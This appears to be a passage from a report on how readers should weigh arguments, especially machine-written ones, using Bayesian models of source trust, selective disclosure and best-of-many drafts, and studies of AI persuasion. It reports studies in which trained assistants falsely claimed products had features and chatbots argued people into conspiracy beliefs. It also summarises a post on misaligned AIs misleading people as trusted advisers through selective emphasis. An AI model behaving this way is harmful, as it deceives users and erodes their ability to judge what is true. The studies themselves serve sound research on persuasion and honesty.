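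Garssen gives the example of Bram Moszkowicz, a Dutch lawyer. The journalist Jort Kelder had accused Moszkowicz of acting immorally by defending both a murdered businessman and the man suspected of killing him. Moszkowicz dismissed Kelder on television as a "quizmaster" who knew nothing about such matters. Garssen counts this reply as a fallacy because Kelder had not claimed to be a legal expert.

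Untrained people seem to dislike replies that attack the other speaker. In *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils read 48 two-line dialogues and rated the second speaker's reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Replies containing a personal attack averaged 3.75, against 5.29 for the others. Direct insults averaged 2.91, accusations of bias 3.9 and accusations of hypocrisy 4.45. Pupils judged attacks most harshly in scientific discussions. *The Confrontation Stage* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009) reports replications in Spain and Indonesia, which also found the largest effects for direct attacks and the smallest for accusations of hypocrisy.

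The pupils may simply have preferred relevant replies, rather than applying a rule about freedom. Some of the supposedly sound replies were personal too. In one exchange, a speaker says "my driving is fine", and the other answers that the speaker has borrowed the car twice and damaged it both times, which is excellent evidence about the speaker's driving. Oaksford and Hahn found no overall difference in belief between three kinds of attack that break the rule and a comparison that doesn't. In the comparison, a researcher vouches for her own honesty and the reply mentions that she has twice been caught tampering with results. Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, modelled changes in belief in a later experiment and concluded that the rule-based theory could not explain them.

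The two theories mostly answer different questions, though. Someone who interrupts a debate to shout that a chatbot wrote the other side's speech may be both behaving badly and giving the audience information they should use. A person reading alone isn't silencing anyone, so the freedom rule gives them little guidance about how much to believe.

A bigger worry is that personal attacks sway people more than they should. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed 439 students and 199 other adults scientific claims followed by an attack on the evidence, on the scientist, or on both. They concluded that attacking the scientist may do as much damage as attacking the evidence. This could be reasonable if the scientist is accused of faking the data, because that would discredit the evidence too, but it would be much harder to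 defend if the scientist is accused only of having something to gain.

### How a claim changes trust in its source

A message is also evidence about its source's reliability, which this report has so far treated as fixed before the reader sees the message. Suppose a reader thinks a stranger is 60% likely to be reliable. A reliable stranger always reports the truth, and an unreliable one flips a coin to decide what to say. The stranger now asserts something that the reader had thought only 10% likely. The chance of this assertion is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26, and only 0.06 of that comes from the stranger being reliable. The reader should therefore lower their trust in the stranger from 60% to 23%, but still raise their belief in the claim from 10% to 31%. If the stranger had instead asserted something the reader thought 90% likely, trust would have risen to 73%.

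Collins and colleagues tested whether people use a source to judge a claim and also use the claim to judge the source. In one example, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict said that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. A less surprising version recommended plenty to drink. In the first pair of experiments, 99 people rated claims before and after learning the source, and 131 others rated sources before and after learning the claim. All ratings ran from 0 to 10.

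| Average change in rating | First study | Repeat on Amazon's Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 (inconclusive) |

Collins and colleagues take the second row to mean that people treat some sources as "anti-reliable", so that their word counts against a claim. As the opening example showed, this is rational only if the source is wrong more often than chance. But participants first rated each claim with no source attached, and may have imagined an ordinary person making it. Learning that the speaker was an addict would then remove credit they had already given, so their ratings could fall even if they didn't count the addict's word against the claim.

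Another experiment, with 416 people, included no mention of reliability. Participants read that someone had made an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated how much they believed a second claim by the same person. For instance, a sports reporter predicted the result of a horse race and then of a yacht race. Average belief in the second claim was about 0.6 points higher after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. Neither group differed clearly from people who saw only the second claim.

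This habit is risky when the reader's own expectations are wrong. Someone who mistakenly thinks imported drugs are dangerous will lose trust in every accurate source that disagrees, and so become harder to correct. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, a computer simulation of agents who judge sources this way, found that the strategy fails systematically under some conditions. *How Good is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2018) compared this strategy with judging sources by whether their claims turn out to be true, and identified conditions in which no strategy helps.

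Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, argue that a rational judgement of credibility has to start from some knowledge that the listener and the source share. In practice, this is a reason to spot-check a source's premises. Suppose a careful source gets 95% of its factual premises right and a careless one gets 70% right. A reader who thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is careful looks up one premise. If it is true, that chance rises only to 67%. If it is false, the chance falls to 20%. Five correct premises in a row would raise it to 87%. These figures assume that the author could not have predicted which premises the reader would check. An author who knows that readers look up only the easy ones can get those right and be careless with the rest.

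### Which machine, doing what?

To use the formula on a machine-written argument, the reader needs values for $s$ and $f$. Knowing that a machine wrote the argument isn't enough to determine either value, because machine-written arguments come from very different models and prompts and receive different amounts of checking. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many groups with different track records, and the probability assigned to it depends on which group one uses.

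Suppose there are 200 machine-written arguments. Half come from people who asked a good model an open question and checked its sources, and 80% of these are sound. The other half come from people who told a model to argue for a conclusion they had already chosen, and 30% of these are sound. As before, 90% of sound arguments look good to the reader. Of the unsound ones, 20% look good in the first group and 60% in the second.

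| Group | Sound and look good | Unsound but look good | Chance that a good-looking one is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, checked | 72 | 4 | 95% |
| Told to persuade | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| Both together | 99 | 46 | 68% |

A reader who knows only that a machine wrote the argument should say 68%, and over many such arguments will be right about that often. But the figure is 27 points too low for every argument in the first group and 29 points too high for every argument in the second. Using it is a fallacy only if the reader could easily have found out more and didn't. Here, learning the prompt would help the reader far more than learning that a machine was involved.

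Narrower groups of sources are better only while there is enough evidence about them. Nobody has a track record for this month's model answering questions about Canadian pharmacies. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest group with a decent record and adjust for known differences, such as an instruction to persuade. The reader should also compare a machine with the actual alternative. If that is an anonymous post, it makes no sense to discount the machine for falling short of a medical journal.

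### When machine origin should add weight

Under the formula, a good-looking argument can also get more weight when it comes from a model than when it comes from a human. Take an anonymous human author whose arguments are sound half the time and whose unsound ones look good 20% of the time. As in the first calculation, a good-looking argument from this author is 82% likely to be sound. A fluent model's unsound arguments look good 60% of the time, three times as often. Its good-looking arguments are therefore as likely to be sound as the human's only if the odds that any given argument of its is sound are also three times as high. The human's odds are 1 to 1, so the model's must be 3 to 1, which means 75% of its arguments are sound. Above 75%, the model's good-looking arguments get more weight than the human's.

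A reader might be 82% confident that a good-looking argument is sound, then learn that a model wrote it. If 90% of the model's arguments on that subject are sound, one that looks good is 93% likely to be sound, so the reader's confidence should rise. If only 60% are sound, the figure is 69%, and the reader's confidence should fall. A reader can therefore be right to give extra credit to a model's calculation and less to the same model's policy argument.

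The most impressive results of 2026 are in mathematics, where AI disproved the Jacobian and polynomial Hirsch conjectures and wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Readers also have the least need of a track record here, because they can check the first result by calculation and rely on a proof checker for the others. This is partly why the record is so clear. In a field without such checks, a model could be just as reliable, but nobody could know it.

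OpenAI's October release is a more useful test, because roughly 400 of its papers came without any Lean code. The three retracted over a sign error are fewer than 1% of these. A true error rate that low would be excellent, but this figure counts only papers in which someone has found and acknowledged a fatal mistake, and only results that OpenAI chose to publish. A mathematician might reasonably give an unchecked paper from this model more credit than one from an unknown amateur, but still wait for a specialist to read it.

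This credit doesn't automatically transfer to other subjects. The experiment with the sports reporter suggests that people carry trust from one claim to the next, and someone impressed by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be tempted to believe the same company's model about drug prices. But success with proofs is at best weak evidence about policy arguments, and vice versa, because they belong to different reference classes.

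Claims that are easy to check can still be false. The lawyer Steven Feldman filed fake citations, even though anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in minutes. A reader who can't check an argument therefore needs to know whether somebody else has, and can't learn that from the subject or the word "machine".

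## Arguments selected because they persuade

A reader can verify every premise in a message and still come away with a false belief, because the writer may have left out contrary facts. To guard against this, the reader has to ask how the writer chose which facts to include.

### The hired arguer

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs help indicate which box it is. For example, a blue stamp is more likely on a box with a diamond than on an empty one. The boxes' owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with only the signs that favour box B.

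The conclusion on that sheet is no evidence of where the diamond is, because the arguer would have written it wherever the diamond was. Yudkowsky allows for an indirect link, since owners who think they have a good case may bid more. By contrast, a curious person who lists all the signs and then calculates an 85% probability for box B would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

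The lines above the conclusion do depend on the boxes, though, if the arguer has to tell the truth. A companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers an arguer who may make only true statements but can leave things out. The reader then sees filtered evidence, which is evidence selected because it favours a conclusion chosen in advance. An arguer with enough signs to choose from can make a reader who takes each statement at face value believe almost anything, but ignoring the statements would throw away real information.

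Yudkowsky's solution is to consider both the statement and the fact that this speaker chose to make it. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a two-thirds bias towards heads or towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability of a heads bias could now be almost anything, and three cases show why.

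| How the speaker chose what to report | Likelihood ratio for a heads bias | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chose those three flips before seeing any results | 8 | 89% |
| Names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Names every head | 1/16 | 6% |

In the last case, the other seven flips must have been tails, so a true report of three heads is strong evidence for a tails bias. In the middle case, the speaker could truthfully report three heads 99.7% of the time with a heads-biased coin, but also 70% of the time with a tails-biased one.

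The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides $100,000, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. If the host always does this, switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host does it only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses.

Yudkowsky also warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore anything unwelcome. People annoyed by an opposing argument usually know their own side's best points already, so they have no reason to assume the arguer is hiding new ones. Someone hearing one side of an unfamiliar question has much more reason to be careful.

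### The best of fifty drafts

A sender can also select among whole arguments by writing many drafts and sending the most convincing one. Suppose a single draft convinces a reader with probability 0.30 if its claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. A convincing draft then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and should raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 86%.

Now suppose that the sender generates $n$ drafts and sends one that will convince the reader, if there is one. The chance of having at least one is 1 minus the chance that they all fail, so the likelihood ratio becomes

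$$\frac{1-(1-0.30)^n}{1-(1-0.05)^n}$$

| Drafts | Chance of a convincing one if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50 | Almost 1 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 52% |

The reader might see the same text in every row. The missing information is in the unconvincing drafts. Someone who could read all 50 drafts would expect about 15 convincing ones if the claim were true and two or three if it were false, and could easily tell the two cases apart.

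This calculation assumes that drafts succeed or fail independently, that the sender can tell which ones will convince the reader, and that failed drafts have no downside for the sender. The first assumption is doubtful. dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case for many false claims. Suppose this is true of half of all false claims, and each draft for the other half has a 10% chance of convincing the reader. A single convincing draft still has a ratio of 6. But the best of 50 now convinces the reader of only about half of false claims, so the ratio is about 2 and belief rises to 67%, which thousands more drafts would hardly lower.

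In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue about political issues with adults in the UK. In some conversations, a second model chose each reply from at least 12 candidates. The researchers had trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. With open Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. With models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, persuasion rose by only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models' replies may vary less, which leaves less to choose from.

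These effects are much smaller than the table might suggest, probably because the drafts were similar and the second model could only guess which would persuade. The experiment also didn't test whether the conclusions were true, so it doesn't measure the likelihood ratio directly.

A reader can compensate for selection by raising their standards. Suppose a single draft then convinces them with probability 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.001 if it is false. If the best of 50 drafts convinces them, the likelihood ratio is about 20, enough to raise belief from 50% to 95%. The reader would reject most single drafts for true claims, but a sender with 50 drafts for a true claim will almost always have one that passes. A working proof checker never accepts a proof of a false claim, so it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came before the proof.

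### When drafts cost something

If each draft takes money or effort, the sender may give up before one succeeds, so a successful argument is more informative. Felgenhauer and Schulte's *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014) models an interested party who looks for arguments in private, spends resources on each attempt, and can hide failures but not invent successes. In one example, the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each attempt has a 7/8 chance of pointing to the truth.

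If persuading the reader is worth four times the cost of an attempt, the sender stops after one failure. Any argument the sender shows must then have come from the first attempt, so the reader can be 87.5% confident in the claim. If persuasion is worth six times the cost, the sender tries again after one failure, and the same argument justifies only 81% confidence. If attempts are free, the sender continues until there is enough favourable evidence, whether or not the claim is true, so that evidence should not persuade a rational reader.

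The reader's best defence in this model is to demand more arguments. Favourable arguments are rarer when the claim is false, so a sender with a false claim is more likely to give up before finding enough of them. Felgenhauer and Schulte conclude that a party that has more at stake, or can search more easily, needs more evidence to be equally persuasive. They say this is one reason a small environmental group can be more convincing than a big firm with the same evidence. For the same reason, a sender who can generate drafts for almost nothing should have to meet a higher standard than one who has to pay a lawyer for each draft.

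### When silence is informative

Sometimes the reader can work out what the sender is hiding. Suppose each drug factory has an inspection grade from 1 to 5, with all grades equally common. A factory can show its certificate or keep it private, but can't forge it. Factories with a 5 will show theirs. The remaining grades average 2.5, so if buyers assume that a factory with no certificate on show has that average grade, factories with a 3 or 4 will want to show theirs too. The remaining 1s and 2s average 1.5, so factories with a 2 also do better by showing theirs. Buyers can then infer that any factory that doesn't show its certificate has a 1.

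Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version of this result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated reader who is well informed about the subject and the sender's aims may not need to hear from a competing side. For a naive or poorly informed reader, even hearing from competing sides isn't generally enough.

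Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that no omitted fact is more favourable than the weakest one shown. Similarly, if a lobbyist has room for five facts about drug imports and includes a weak one, the reader can infer that the lobbyist had nothing stronger to use instead.

All this requires the reader to know that there is something to hide. Milgrom notes that his main result in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes later models in which full disclosure fails because the reader doesn't know how much evidence the sender has, and the sender can't prove that there is no more. For example, suppose half of all factories would pass an inspection. If every factory has been inspected, silence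 means failure. If only half have been inspected, silence should lower the reader's confidence that a factory would pass from 50% to 33%, so some factories can safely hide a bad result.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study senders who can run extra experiments in private. If the reader knows the maximum number of experiments the sender can run, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by running that many and publishing them all, even if the extra ones are pointless. If the reader is sufficiently unsure of the maximum, this may not work, and the sender can lose credibility. Dai and colleagues mention drug trials as an example. Companies and other sponsors reported only about 41% of 4,209 trials to the US regulator within the required year. It is even harder to know how many drafts someone could have generated with a language model.

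People may also withhold facts because disclosing them is costly, as *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes, or because the reader has only a few options, a case that *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines. Once a voter is 60% sure, and that is enough for them to vote yes, a campaign gains nothing by revealing facts that would make them 90% sure. So its silence doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden facts are bad.

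Selected arguments are even harder to weigh when the reader doesn't know the sender's aim. Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* (2006) models an expert who may be honest or biased, and a reader who knows neither which it is nor how many arguments exist. The biased expert reveals some unfavourable arguments to look honest. Dziuda mentions an advertisement for the database program dBase IV which admitted that it cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well. When the reader knows which way the expert might be biased, but not whether the expert is biased, they should ignore the concessions and count only the favourable arguments. This matters for machine-written text because anyone can ask a model to include concessions.

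Real readers are often too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders in a laboratory game withheld unfavourable information, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Even telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect in *Just the Facts* (2026). In *Verification Required* (2026), where language models played similar games, one model left out so much as a sender that receivers grew more sceptical and were harder to persuade, but senders gained an advantage when their statements were harder to verify.

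### Are machines different?

People were selecting arguments for their persuasiveness long before language models existed. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) uses simulations to study a strategy associated with the tobacco industry, in which a propagandist passes on only the genuine studies that favour the industry. Honest research sometimes gives the wrong answer by chance, so sharing only those results can lead an audience to a false belief. This strategy is also cheaper and less risky than paying for new studies. The simulations show that it can work, but not that it explains what happened with tobacco.

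Arguments can be selected for persuasiveness without a propagandist. If thousands of people post arguments about drug imports and readers share the ones they find convincing, the post that reaches a million people has been selected from many because it persuades, even if its author wrote only one draft and believed every word.

Machines mainly lower the price of producing arguments to choose from. A lobbyist who would have paid for five drafts might generate 50 with a language model, which in the simple calculation lowers the likelihood ratio from 3.7 to 1.08. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that faster computers have similarly made it easier for economists to search for favourable results, so economists may need to provide more supporting checks. They note that appendices grew from about 6% of an article in *Econometrica* in 1985 to about 21% in 2009.

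Machines also make it easy to tailor an argument to each reader. Suppose a sender has 50 drafts arguing for a false claim, each of which would convince 5% of readers, and different drafts convince different readers. Sending everyone the same draft would convince about 5% of a large audience, but sending each reader a draft that suits them could convince 92%.

To tailor arguments, the sender would have to predict each reader's reaction, which seems difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of using information about participants, including their political views and demographics, and personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. They tested models available by May 2025, and newer ones may be better at it. Tailoring isn't always bad for the reader, either. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that both sides can benefit when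 firms or campaigns choose facts to suit each person. The effects depend on factors such as how much competition there is and whether people are wary of senders collecting their data.

If selection is what weakens an argument, machine authorship should matter mostly as evidence of selection. Suppose 60% of senders who use a machine pick the best of 50 drafts, compared with 20% of those who write their own, and everyone else sends their only draft. Suppose also that human and machine drafts are equally good. A reader who starts out 50% confident in a claim and finds the message convincing should then have the following confidence in it.

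| What the reader knows about selection | Human author | Machine author |
|---|---|---|
| Only how common it is for this kind of author | 66% | 56% |
| This was the only draft | 86% | 86% |
| This was the best of 50 drafts | 52% | 52% |

The machine label justifies a discount in the first row, but it adds nothing once the reader knows how many drafts there were. A reader who kept discounting the machine's only draft, while trusting a human's best of 50, would have things backwards. (If a machine's drafts for false claims are more convincing than a human's, that is a separate reason for a discount.)

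How much weight an argument deserves also depends on what the sender selected for. If someone generates 50 drafts, checks the facts in each and keeps the most accurate one, it deserves more weight than a single unchecked draft, even though the sender rejected as many drafts as someone who kept the most persuasive of 50.

### What if nobody asked the machine to persuade?

Suppose the reader asks a language model whether drug imports would cut patients' bills without making medicines less safe, and reads the first answer. No lobbyist has chosen the conclusion or picked the best draft, so the main reason to discount the argument is gone. If the reader keeps asking until the model gives the answer they hoped for, that reason returns, and the discount is calculated the same way as when a lobbyist picks the draft.

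Training can also introduce selection before anyone asks a question. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust models to give answers that people rate highly, and people may prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine Bullshit* with a simulated shopping assistant. The user wanted a product with a particular feature, and the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way.

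Before training for user satisfaction, the small model Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 87.5% of cases where it did and 11.8% of cases where it didn't. After training, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%, so the likelihood ratio of the model's "yes" fell from 7.4 to 1.4. A shopper who thought there was a 50% chance that the product had the feature should have gone up to 88% on hearing "yes" from the original model, but only to 59% on hearing it from the trained one. When the model had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. Liang and colleagues think that the model's estimates of the truth had not become much worse, but that its statements no longer followed them closely.

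That drop is almost as large as the one in the calculation with 50 drafts, and nobody told the assistant to sell the product. But the result comes from one small model that researchers trained for immediate satisfaction, so it shows what such training can do rather than how much to discount today's commercial models.

A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that a persuasive AI might be a trusted adviser rather than the salesman people wrongly imagine. Such an adviser would usually be right, and would mislead by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. The author admits to lacking a strong justification for that last point. Still, the reasoning about silence would be least useful against such an adviser, because it only works if the reader suspects that the adviser has an aim. One partial test is to ask the model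 the same question in two conversations, once as someone who hopes that imports are safe and once as someone who hopes they are not. If the model gives the hoped-for answer both times, neither answer is much evidence about imports.

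## Machine persuasion and truth

Readers can discount a message when they know how its sender chose it. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), Deller, a doctoral student in philosophy at Cambridge, argues that once highly persuasive AI arguments are common, people will have less justification for the beliefs they form through argument, whoever makes the argument.

### How persuasion could undercut belief

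Undercutting defeat occurs when a person loses the justification for a belief because its basis turns out to be unreliable, without gaining evidence that the belief is false. Someone who reads 20 °C on a thermometer and then discovers that the needle is stuck loses that reason to think it is 20 °C but gains no reason to think it isn't.

Deller's premises are that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that technical difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. These premises lead to undercutting defeat only if we add that readers can't tell persuasive arguments for truths from persuasive arguments for falsehoods. Like the stuck needle, the feeling of being convinced would then be the same whatever the facts were.

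Being convinced by an argument could also gradually become a less reliable sign that its conclusion is true. Suppose that half of the conclusions people and machines argue for are true. Human arguments convince a certain reader 60% of the time when the conclusion is true and 15% of the time when it is false. A super-persuasive AI convinces the same reader 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false. The reader doesn't know who wrote any given argument.

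| Share of arguments that come from the AI | Chance that a convincing argument has a true conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 51% |
| All | 50% |

The human arguments are equally good in every row that has any, but the reader can't tell them from the AI's and so has to be wary of the human ones too. A reader who learned that a person had written the argument could go back to 80%. If Deller is right, information about sources will become more valuable.

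The table assumes that the AI is indifferent to the truth, whereas Deller says only that it may not be reliably truthful. Suppose instead that it argues for the true side of a question 80% of the time and convinces the reader 95% of the time, whichever side it takes. A convincing argument from it then has an 80% chance of being right, but the reader could have reached the same 80% by asking which side the AI takes, without reading the argument. When an argument is equally likely to convince people whether or not it is right, finding it convincing adds no evidence beyond knowing which side its author takes.

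The defeat doesn't extend to every argument. Anyone can still put two inputs into the function that disproved the Jacobian conjecture and get the same output twice, however persuasive machines become. A reader of the message about drug imports can still spot the gap between pharmacy prices and patients' bills. Super-persuasive AI mainly threatens the premises that readers take on trust and the steps that they judge by feel. Beliefs that people formed before such systems existed are also safe from this particular problem, since no AI wrote the arguments in a textbook from 1990. (A good enough persuader might convince readers that they have checked a step when they haven't, which is a reason to let a program or a second person do the checking.)

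This narrower conclusion also keeps Deller's argument from undermining itself. If AI persuasion undercut every belief that people reach through argument, it would also undercut the belief that it has this effect. But readers can still assess a short argument if they can look up the evidence for its premises.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

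| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them train with the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could argue with it, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness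 rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies was more effective. It normally wrote about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say rather than from eloquence that no human can match.

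The AI also persuaded people to donate more money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, the average donation rose by 21 pence among people who talked to the AI and by 7 pence among those who talked to a canvasser, even though the canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity.

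These results show that AI is already more persuasive than human experts, at least in text conversations between strangers, but not that it can convince anyone of anything. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A lasting shift of about 2 points from a single conversation is small, though people may talk to AI hundreds of times.

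Deller's premise also concerns future systems, and the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are more informative about those. They tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. On average, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was 1.59 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their later training were 3.50 points apart. Persuasiveness may therefore jump when developers change their training methods, even for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

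### Facts, true and false

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared ways of persuading by randomly giving the models one of eight instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the other person's own experiences. Across the instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion.

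The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness among 13 groups of humans and AIs. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and were just as persuasive as the AI at their speed, which made about 12.

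It is encouraging that people respond more to apparent evidence than to psychological technique, but this should favour the truth only if true claims usually have more facts behind them and false facts are less persuasive than true ones. In their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims went with about equal amounts of persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation).

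One explanation is that readers rely on cues that used to be informative. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls the fluency and helpfulness of language models "honest non-signals". People who speak fluently about a difficult subject have usually thought about it, so listeners reasonably treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. But a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong, so its fluency, though real, isn't evidence of knowledge. Maynard notes that people learned to be sceptical of advertising, so they may learn to ignore these cues too.

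In the 2025 experiments, checkers rated 81% of the AI models' claims as accurate, but accuracy varied a lot. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was more persuasive than the one from August 2024 but about 13 percentage points less accurate. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated that 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

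However, making things up didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. The errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason the claims worked. Another kind of training, in which models copied successful earlier conversations, made them nearly 5 percentage points more accurate without noticeably changing how persuasive they were.

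Deller's premise about truthfulness is therefore plausible for systems whose developers aim only at persuasion, but nothing here suggests that a persuasive system has to be inaccurate. Human advocates also don't set a high standard for accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

### Arguing for and against conspiracies

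Conspiracy theories offer a more direct test of whether persuasion favours the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with AI could durably reduce belief in them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also increase belief. Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. One experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and another used the standard version.

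| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |

The differences in effect size between the two directions could be due to chance. In the experiment without safeguards, participants also thought the chatbot arguing for the theory made stronger arguments and told them more that was new than the one arguing against it, and their trust in AI increased more. This may be partly because the chatbot agreed with a suspicion they already had.

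So the debunking results show that AI can move people towards the truth, but they don't show that it does so because the truth is more persuasive. A participant who noticed only that the chatbot had made a strong case would have learned almost nothing about whether the theory was true. This is close to the situation Deller describes, even though the model is far from super-persuasive.

The truth did have an advantage among people who changed their minds a lot. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. If equal numbers of people talk to each kind of chatbot, someone who has moved that far has a two-in-three chance of having heard the case against the theory. That is weak evidence, and the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. Also, some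 conspiracy theories are true, so moving against the theory only approximates moving towards the truth.

Two further findings are more hopeful. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the chatbot's arguments. Discrediting a source should only undo its effect, so the further drop makes sense only if the corrections also contained good evidence against the theory. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues greatly reduced the standard model's ability to promote conspiracies by telling it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Such an instruction gives true claims an advantage that readers' own judgement didn't give them, but readers can deliberately rely on that advantage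 only if they know about the instruction.

### A few suppliers of arguments

McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?* raises a different worry, about something that could happen even if AI were no more persuasive than people and gave only genuine arguments. In a draft of the paper, McKenna rejects the idea that being persuaded by a chatbot is irrational. Someone who changes their mind after hearing good arguments about taxes from a chatbot is responding to evidence. When they can't check the facts, they have reason to trust the chatbot less than a person only if chatbots are generally less reliable.

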